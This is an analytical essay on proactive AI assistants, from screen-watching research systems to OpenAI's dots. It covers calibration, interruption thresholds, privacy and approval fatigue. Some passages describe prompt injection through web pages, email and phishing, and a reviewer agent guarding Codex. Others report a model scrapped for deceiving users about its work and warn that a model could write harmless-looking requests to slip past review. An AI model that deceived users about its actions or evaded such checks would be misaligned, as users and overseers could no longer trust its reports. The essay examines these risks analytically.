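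The system adds to this collection in three steps. First, a language model proposes statements explaining what the latest screenshots suggest about the user and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. Next, the system retrieves earlier statements that share words with the new ones, giving less weight to older statements, and a language model classifies them as identical, similar or unrelated. Finally, the system revises the related statements using the new evidence.

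In one example, the model generates the statement that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6. It then records that he sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, also with a confidence of 6. It revises the statement to say that he "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

That is a large jump. If one piece of evidence raised a belief from 0.5 to 0.6, a second, independent piece of the same strength would raise it to only 0.69 under Bayes' rule. A language model writes these scores instead of calculating them, so they need not follow the rule.

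Shaikh and colleagues tested the confidence scores with 18 people, who each ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. The participants judged 76% true, including all those with a confidence of 10. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), was 0.17, where 0 is perfect. Without the retrieval step, it was 0.36.

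In the test with five people and five days of screenshots, 79% of the statements were true, but the Brier score was 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues call the model calibrated in both tests, which seems generous. Giving every email statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18, and giving every screenshot statement 0.5 would have scored 0.25, better than the model did. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence because it makes an assistant more hesitant, but a confidence of 0.6 doesn't reliably mean a 60% chance of being true.

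### Deciding whether to make a suggestion

Shaikh and colleagues also built Gumbo, an assistant that uses these statements to suggest help. After seeing a wedding invitation, for example, it looked for a suit rental within its user's budget. It carries out a suggestion itself only if doing so has no irreversible effects, so it would not order the suit.

To decide whether to interrupt, Gumbo uses LookOut's action threshold, but counts the harm of a missed chance, M, separately from the benefit of a useful suggestion, B:

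p* = C / (B + C + M)

C is the harm of an unwanted suggestion. If B is 6, C is 4 and M is 2, Gumbo should interrupt when the suggestion has more than a one-in-three chance of being useful.

Gumbo has a language model estimate the probability, the benefit and both harms from what it has recorded about the person, instead of using default numbers. The tests of confidence did not check these estimates. Too many suggestions passed the threshold because the formula is applied to each one separately, so Shaikh and colleagues added a limit of one suggestion a minute, which would still allow 480 in an eight-hour day.

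The five people who tried Gumbo rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One received a plan for moving house that accounted for their budget, roommate and moving date. Another, who enjoys planning trips, received a few ideas for a honeymoon instead of a complete itinerary. But about a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track and then failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. Others came when the person was finishing the task or had already finished it. The participants were acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, so they may have been unusually forgiving.

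A newer assistant, Coco, learns each person's threshold from her reactions. Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built it partly on General User Models. If it learned only from rejected offers, it might learn to stay silent, so it also looks back for moments when the person got stuck, repeated an operation or asked for help. Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers scored it with:

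F1 = 2W / (2W + U + R)

W is the number of welcome offers, U the number of unwelcome ones, and R the number of times the person had to ask for help. The average rose from 0.199 to 0.515. In a separate trial, one of the researchers found that Coco first learned to help whenever "TODO" was on the screen, and later only when the researcher was filling in the gap.

The F1 score can also rise when people stop asking for help. With 5 welcome offers, 5 unwelcome ones and 10 requests, F1 is 0.40. If the person gives up on Coco and makes only 2 requests, F1 rises to 0.59 even though the offers are no better. In tests with simulated users, training the same underlying model raised the false alarm rate from 5% to 25%, though Shao and colleagues point out that the untrained model had hardly ever offered help. The model's F1 score rose from 0.04 to 0.52 for a user who wanted as much automation as possible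 but stayed at 0.39 for one who wanted help only when stuck.

### Asking for the intention first

An assistant can avoid guessing the goal by having the user state it. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the Intent Assistant, built for people who get distracted at their computers. If a user types "study", the assistant asks what subject they will study and what materials they will use. Every two seconds, a language model compares the user's screen with the stated intention and gives a distraction score from 0 to 1. If the score stays at 0.5 or above for four seconds, the assistant displays a message asking whether the user would like to return to the task. It repeats the message every 30 seconds until they do, then praises them.

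A video site can be work or a distraction, depending on what the user said they would do. If the user has said they want to rest, a work document counts as a distraction.

Choi and colleagues tested the detector on 77 hours of activity, made by splicing together recordings of different tasks. It classified 80.5% of moments correctly from the first statement alone. Adding the answers to the clarifying questions, which took a few seconds at the start, raised this to 87.1%. Adding simulated corrections from the user raised it only to 87.8%.

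Twenty-two people then used each of three programs for a week: the assistant, a program that only recorded their activity, and a reminder that displayed their intention and repeated it every 25 minutes.

| Measure | Recording only | Simple reminder | Intent Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time off task, estimated by AI | – | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| Activity matched intention (1–5) | – | 4.23 | 4.44 |
| Focus (1–5) | 2.90 | 3.34 | 3.74 |
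| Freedom from disruption (1–5) | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.09 |

The fall in time off task is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure relies on the same kind of score that triggers the messages. People may have learned to avoid screens that the model flagged. Their own ratings also suggest an improvement, but the gain over a simple reminder is small, and the assistant did worse on disruption by a larger margin. An assistant that interrupts people to protect their concentration has to be right very often, but users marked 31% of the detections they commented on as wrong.

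### Passing interests and stale goals

Even a perfect transcript of someone's screen doesn't necessarily show why she is doing something. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who compares house prices and schools in another city. She may want a stable home for a growing family, or to leave a place where she no longer belongs.

Tempo groups screen events into actions, actions into activities, and activities into long-term pursuits that the user can edit. It also draws on a questionnaire about the user's life. After a week, 14 people rated 80% of the inferred pursuits as accurate. Versions without the questionnaire, or without both the questionnaire and the grouping, did almost as well, at 79%. But participants rated even the full system's set of pursuits only 0.57, on a scale from −3 to 3, for reflecting what mattered to them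 and not just what they had happened to do. Tempo merged activities that merely occurred together, gave too much weight to work, and sometimes inferred a career change from mundane actions.

A screen also shows things the person never chose to see. One email user in Shaikh and colleagues' study found that the system had inferred something about the user's interests from a phishing message, with fairly high confidence. Anyone who can email a person may therefore be able to change what an assistant infers about them.

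*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, November 2026) proposed storing goals as a connected graph. Each goal would have entries for what the person wants, who is responsible, who else is involved, when and where the work happens, why it matters and how the person will do it. The "why" entry links a goal to the broader goals it serves, and the "how" entry links it to smaller steps. The graph would also mark which goals the person has endorsed and which the system has only inferred.

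In the photo folder, the "what" might be clear file names. If the "why" is to send three pictures to her sister tonight, the assistant should leave the other 37 alone. If it is to build a family archive, renaming all 40 makes sense. The proposal could plausibly keep an assistant from mistaking a passing task for a lasting interest, but Molinaro and colleagues have not tested a system. They also acknowledge that the available evidence, such as documents and messages, records what people have done, while a goal is about what they want next.

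Goals can go out of date too. General User Models deal with this by reducing the relevance of old statements:

adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−2 × decay × age in days)

A statement with a decay score of 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, keeps 45% of its relevance after a day and less than 1% after a week. A statement that scores 0.1 keeps 82% after a day and 25% after a week. But a goal can end suddenly. Once someone has rented a suit, a suggestion about suits is useless, no matter how recent the invitation was.

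A goal that the user has stated or corrected can also go out of date. The Intent Assistant keeps using the goal people typed at the start of a session, so it would treat a sensible change of plan as a distraction. Tempo never alters a description that the user has edited, which protects the correction but also leaves it in place after the user's circumstances change. Molinaro and colleagues suggest recording deadlines and whether each goal is active, completed or abandoned, but warn that asking users to confirm every change would be a burden.

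### Does it help to show the guess?

The main argument for showing users an inferred goal is that people recognise a goal more easily than they describe it. One Poppins user said of the objectives it inferred, "I just didn't know until I saw it". It is hard to tell whether such a person already had the goal or adopted it after seeing it, as with the simulated writers who discovered their intents in conversation.

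People also checked Poppins's guesses less carefully than its design assumes. Lam and colleagues saw them quickly confirm objectives that were not obviously wrong. Some said they wanted to change a tool and moved the cursor over the controls, but then didn't change it. Even so, more people said they had enough control with Poppins than with the chat assistant. They could feel in control without exercising that control, like the students who steered a robot arm without noticing that it had taken over.

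An assistant should treat a quick confirmation as weak evidence. Suppose its guess has a 0.75 probability of being right, and people confirm 98% of right guesses and 60% of wrong ones. A confirmation then raises that probability only to 0.83. A rewritten objective is much more informative, because few people would bother to rewrite a correct guess.

Showing the guess seems most useful when it is a single line about the current task, rather than a long list of statements about the user's life. The user can check one line in seconds, and correcting it can save minutes of waiting for the wrong tool. Gumbo's users could edit or delete every statement, but one preferred to hide those about ability, even true ones, and said, "Just show me the suggestions." Deciding whether "is unhappy with their job" is accurate takes more thought than dismissing a bad suggestion, and the list keeps growing.

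Molinaro and colleagues recommend asking people mainly when different readings of a goal would lead to substantially different actions, which is also when REVOIR's questions have value. The assistant could keep its other inferences available for inspection without making the person supervise it. This still relies on the assistant to detect that another reading is possible, which is hardest when it is confident in the wrong one.

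### Other people on the screen

A screenshot taken to learn about one person often contains messages from several others. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a method for inferring people's motivations from their screens. The model is instructed to transcribe the screen word for word and told that the user has consented to the inclusion of names and emails, but the user cannot consent for the friends and colleagues who wrote to her.

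General User Models have a filter called Audit, which checks what kind of information is on the screen, whom it concerns and whether the user would expect the system to record it. Audit infers those expectations from the user's past behaviour, so if she has never shared financial details with anyone, it should block her bank password. But one participant had discussed sensitive topics with other people, and Audit wrongly treated this as permission to save information about those topics. In the email test, people flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations. One was surprised to find friends mentioned by name, and Audit has no comparable record of what those friends would accept.

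Users of the Intent Assistant had similar worries. One switched it off when handling payments, and another was uneasy when it commented on a private chat. Tempo deletes screenshots with recognisable card numbers before analysing them, and it lets people pause recording or exclude particular programs. These controls work only if people remember that the assistant is watching, and two of Gumbo's five users sometimes forgot.

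Tempo and the Intent Assistant sent screenshots to Google's Gemini models, while Coco analysed them on the user's machine with a single consumer graphics card. Local analysis keeps the images away from an AI company, but the assistant still reads other people's messages and stores what it infers from them.

It may also offer little protection at work, where the employer often owns the machine. Choi and colleagues excluded company employees from their study over data security concerns. Molinaro and colleagues warn that a record of workers' goals could be used to monitor them, and argue that managers should not see it by default.

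## OpenAI's dots and other assistants that work between conversations

Gumbo and the Intent Assistant watch a person's screen while she is using it. By late 2026, several companies offered assistants that keep working after she leaves. OpenAI launched its version, called dots, on September 29, 2026, for subscribers to its more expensive ChatGPT plans, and extended it to ChatGPT Plus on December 2.

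A dot is an AI agent with its own cloud computer and web browser. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). The dot monitors ongoing work and suggests or completes the next step, but asks for approval before sensitive actions.

A dot doesn't need its user's attention while it works. It interrupts her when it reports a result or asks for permission, and it can do harm by changing something while she is away. Some dots can now text their users' phones, whereas the Office Assistant could bother only people who were already using Office.

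### Help for people who would not ask

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argues that most people don't know how to use AI well and find it hard to learn new ways of working. He said "the activation energy's a little too high", The Decoder reported. An assistant that finds useful work by itself would spare them the effort of learning.

As a more explicit alternative, OpenAI also lets users set up automations that start when something changes in a connected app (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). The user has to describe what ChatGPT should follow and how it should respond, so someone who never thinks to check the price of a TV she has already bought won't set up an automation for it.

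Altman's argument also has the awkward implication that people who don't know what an AI agent can do will find it harder to set sensible limits for it or to tell whether an action it proposes is safe.

According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with ChatGPT's memory of its user and then learns how she likes to work. It keeps learning from feedback, including what standard of work she expects, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). OpenAI considers a dot most valuable when it delivers finished work before she has thought of asking, which is also when she has told it least about what she wants.

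### A refund on a TV

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who bought a TV a few weeks ago. Her dot notices that the TV is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once she approves. Presumably it first has to find a record of the purchase.

| Step | User's attention | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the purchase | None | The dot reads private messages while searching |
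| Notice the lower price | None | The sale is on a similar model |
| Check the store's policy | None | The dot overlooks a deadline or an exclusion |
| Ask for approval | She reads a message and replies | She misses it, or approves without checking |
| Start the refund request | None, unless the store has questions | The store gets a mistaken claim in her name |

OpenAI puts the approval just before the dot first contacts the store on her behalf. Whether the approval is worth having depends on what a mistake would do and on whether she sees the request. Suppose there is a 0.95 probability that she wants the refund and is entitled to it. She might already have returned the TV, for example. A valid claim is worth $300, a mistaken one does $50 of harm, and answering the dot takes attention worth $2:

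value of claiming without asking = 0.95 × 300 − 0.05 × 50 = $282.50

value of asking first = 0.95 × 300 − 2 = $283

Asking is worth only 50 cents more, even if she always replies. If she overlooks one request in ten until the offer has expired, the value of asking drops to about $254. With these numbers, she would do better to let the dot claim such refunds without asking.

The result is different for a decision that is harder to reverse. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot*, Amanda Caswell contrasts letting an AI find a better internet deal with letting it sign her up with a new provider. Suppose the new deal would save her $100, but an unwanted contract would do $500 of harm. If the dot is 95% sure she wants the deal, as sure as it was about the TV, signing up without asking has an expected value of $70. Asking has an expected value of $93, or about $83 if she overlooks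 one request in ten, so the dot should ask.

The TV example also makes the dot look good because the saving is so large. If a dot asked its user about every $2 price drop, the interruptions wouldn't be worth the money saved.

### Where reading ends and acting begins

In both examples, the dot can do its research without changing anything, and the user decides what happens next. The boundary of this read-only work is less clear than it looks, though it seems a natural limit for an assistant that nobody is watching.

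An assistant can disclose private information just by reading a web page, because the address it requests can carry that information to whoever runs the site. Searching for a better internet deal, for example, could reveal where someone lives and what they pay. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally has no network access, and in its default mode it needs the user's permission even to fetch a web page.

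An attacker may put instructions for an AI assistant in a web page or email that it reads, which is known as prompt injection. An assistant that can only read and report might then repeat false information, while one that can also send messages might forward a private document to the attacker.

A small action can also settle a choice that belonged to the user. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes a dot that the technology journalist Casey Newton tested for his newsletter. The dot drafted an email to a lawyer about a vacation policy and declined an invitation to a radio show that conflicted with his schedule. Newton could rewrite or delete a draft, but a refusal goes to someone else, who may then invite another guest. A person might sometimes prefer to move the other appointment.

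### Permissions, rules and a second check

OpenAI's *Introducing dots* distinguishes permission to use an app from approval of a particular action. A user might give a dot permission once to read and send her email, but the dot could still ask her before sending each message. Users can also set preferences in advance through Custom Rules, and dots have to pass a separate check before they act, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

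OpenAI describes a check of this kind for Codex in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). The check in dots may differ, but both address the problem of supervising an agent without constantly interrupting its user. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. It needs approval for anything outside. With Auto-review, a second AI agent gives or refuses that approval after considering what the user intended, the security rules and the likely effects of the action.

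The reviewer is separate from the main agent because an agent whose job is to finish the task has a reason to treat requests for approval as obstacles. When the reviewer refuses a request, it explains why so that Codex can look for a safer method. After repeated refusals, the system stops the work.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex carried out 9,280 of them in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user if she were approving actions herself. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. If each approval takes ten seconds, the 720 requests would have taken her two hours, while the three take half a minute.

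This saves a lot of attention, but it is harder to judge how much safety it gives up. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went further than it should have, for example by deleting something irreversibly. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the tests also included other kinds of damage. Trębacz and colleagues say it let those other cases through mostly because it rated them as not serious enough to stop, and that researchers often agreed.

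On real work, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. OpenAI uses this figure to measure convenience. It is weak evidence of safety because a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The users were also OpenAI employees, who probably understand an agent's requests better than most ChatGPT subscribers do.

### When more requests stop fewer mistakes

Trębacz and colleagues list three ways frequent requests for approval make people less safe. Some users switch to a mode with no restrictions. Others approve commands they don't fully understand because they lack the expertise or are tired of reviewing. Still others write rules that allow too much. At OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which can start almost any program, including one that deletes files.

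The same could happen with a dot. Someone who is tired of approving refund claims might let it deal with shops without her approval, which would also allow it to cancel her orders.

Asking more often can let more mistakes through. Suppose a dot asks its user about 1,000 actions in a year, or nearly three a day. A hundred are risky, and ten of those are mistakes. The other 900 are routine, and only one of those is a mistake. The user spots every mistake in the requests she reads and approves the rest without looking.

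| What the dot asks about | Share she reads | Mistakes stopped | Mistakes that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky actions only | All | 10 | 1 |
| Everything | All | 11 | 0 |
| Everything | One in five | 2.2 | 8.8 |

Asking about everything is safer only if she reads more than 91% of the requests. Otherwise, the routine ones do harm by getting her used to approving without looking. The dot also has to identify which actions are risky, and if it mistakes a risky action for a routine one, it won't ask her about it.

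The evidence for approval fatigue is weaker than this example might suggest. Trębacz and colleagues observed the overly broad rules directly, but they did not measure how often people approve requests unread, or how this changes as requests become more frequent. They also wrote about programmers, who may receive hundreds of requests in a long session, while a person whose dot asks for approval twice a day might read both requests.

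Even a careful reader depends on the agent's account of what it is doing. The day before OpenAI launched dots, it announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra, which the company says is much better aligned. Such deception matters more for work between conversations than for a chat, because the user does not see the work and may have only the agent's report. Auto-review would not fully solve the problem. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

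### From a daily briefing to a text message

OpenAI's first attempt at proactive help, ChatGPT Pulse, interrupted people much less. Introduced in September 2025, it worked in the background and delivered its results in one daily briefing. Adam Fry, who led the product, told Platformer that the aim was to "do work asynchronously for you" and then select what was worth showing. The company was already exploring how Pulse could deliver work "at the right moments throughout the day", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Knows What You Need Before You Ask*.

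On October 28, 2026, OpenAI began letting Pro users in the United States exchange texts with their dots. A dot can text its user without being asked, with updates that "may be relevant" to her. It can't text anyone else, and OpenAI gets no access to her other conversations. These limits protect her privacy, but the dot's messages still arrive on the phone she uses to keep in touch with friends and family.

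A dot shouldn't text the user just because something is relevant. In the PITCH tests, AI models that relied on relevance alone often spoke too early. A dot should also consider what the user would lose if it waited. If the TV sale runs until Sunday, it can tell her in tomorrow morning's briefing, but if two of her appointments clash in an hour, it should text her now because the briefing would come too late.

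A delayed message can go out of date, so a dot would have to keep revising its plans. Suppose it notices the sale at 11 p.m. and schedules a text for 9 a.m. If she claims the refund herself at 8, the dot should cancel the text. If the store announces that the sale ends at midnight, the dot has to decide whether $300 is worth waking her for. A strict rule against texting at night would let her sleep, but she would lose the money, so she might prefer quiet hours with an exception for large sums. OpenAI's note on texting does not mention quiet hours or explain how a dot decides that an update is relevant.

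Another recent OpenAI feature requires far less of the user. Since October 9, Codex has been able to predict her next message and show it in the box where she types. She can press Tab to accept it, but Codex does nothing until she sends it. If the guess is wrong, she can type something else. This works only while she is at the keyboard, so it could never alert her about the TV.

### Early reports from users

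Newton was more impressed with dots than with the other agents he had tried. His dot also answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped fill in a form for an insurance broker. To complete the form, it found his lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents. This kind of job suits an agent that works alone because most of the work is finding information, and a person can check the completed form quickly.

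John Voorhees, who attended the launch, used a dot for several days and came to rely on it more and more. It began without access to his other tools and asked for each one when a task required it (Voorhees, 2026, *OpenAI's Dots*). He writes that the requests "felt natural" and did not annoy him. Asking at that point has a clear advantage over requesting a long list of permissions at the start, because the user can see what the access is for.

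His experience is encouraging but doesn't settle the question of approval fatigue. A dot should request access less often once it has the tools it needs, but it may keep requesting approval for actions for as long as it works. A reviewer trying a new product also has more reason to read each request than someone who has owned it for six months.

Voorhees found that results could be hard to retrieve. Each user could have only one dot, which handled all its tasks in a single conversation that the search function did not cover. He had to scroll back to find things the dot had sent him earlier in the day. He got round this by moving larger projects into separate Codex conversations and having the dot manage them. A dot that works quietly all day may therefore need less of its user's attention during a task but require some afterwards to find the results. If an approval request gets buried in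 the same conversation, the refund may expire while the dot waits for an answer.

Technology journalists wrote these reports in the first days after the launch, before dots could send texts or were available to Plus subscribers. The reports show that a dot can do useful work, but not how often it fails or how people feel about it after a few months.

### Meta's Muse

Muse is a separate consumer service, whereas dots are part of ChatGPT and OpenAI presents them mainly as help with work. In *OpenAI's Dots Dichotomy*, Siegler (2026) prefers Muse, which he finds particularly good at being proactive. He also thinks an assistant that can do everything may go unused because people don't know where to start, and that it helps if the assistant takes the initiative.

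Siegler and Newton reached nearly opposite conclusions, and Siegler suspects this is partly because they wanted different things. Newton is running a business, while Siegler has used Muse to book a flight. Neither verdict is a reliable general ranking of how well the two assistants infer goals.

Dots require a subscription, while Muse is free and Meta plans to fund it by taking a share of transactions. This gives Meta a reason to value suggestions that lead to purchases over those that don't. Meta might earn something if Muse found a user a cheaper internet provider, but not if it found that the current provider was already the best choice. There is no evidence that Muse favours purchases, but the threshold for acting depends on whose benefit is counted, and users cannot easily check this from the suggestions they receive.

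### What would show that dots help

Altman said at the launch that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, but that figure doesn't show how many use dots. OpenAI's release notes from September 21 to October 30 describe what dots can do without reporting how often people accept their help, ignore their messages or undo their actions.

OpenAI already collects some of these numbers for Codex. It monitors how often the agent asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves, how much delay this process adds and how often users overrule the decision. With the same figures for dots, OpenAI could see whether dots ask less often as they learn and whether people stop answering them.

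A high approval rate could mean that dots have learned what users want or that users have stopped reading the requests. OpenAI could tell which by occasionally sending a harmless but obviously wrong request, such as a refund claim for something the user never bought, and counting how many people approve it. However, each test would also interrupt the user.
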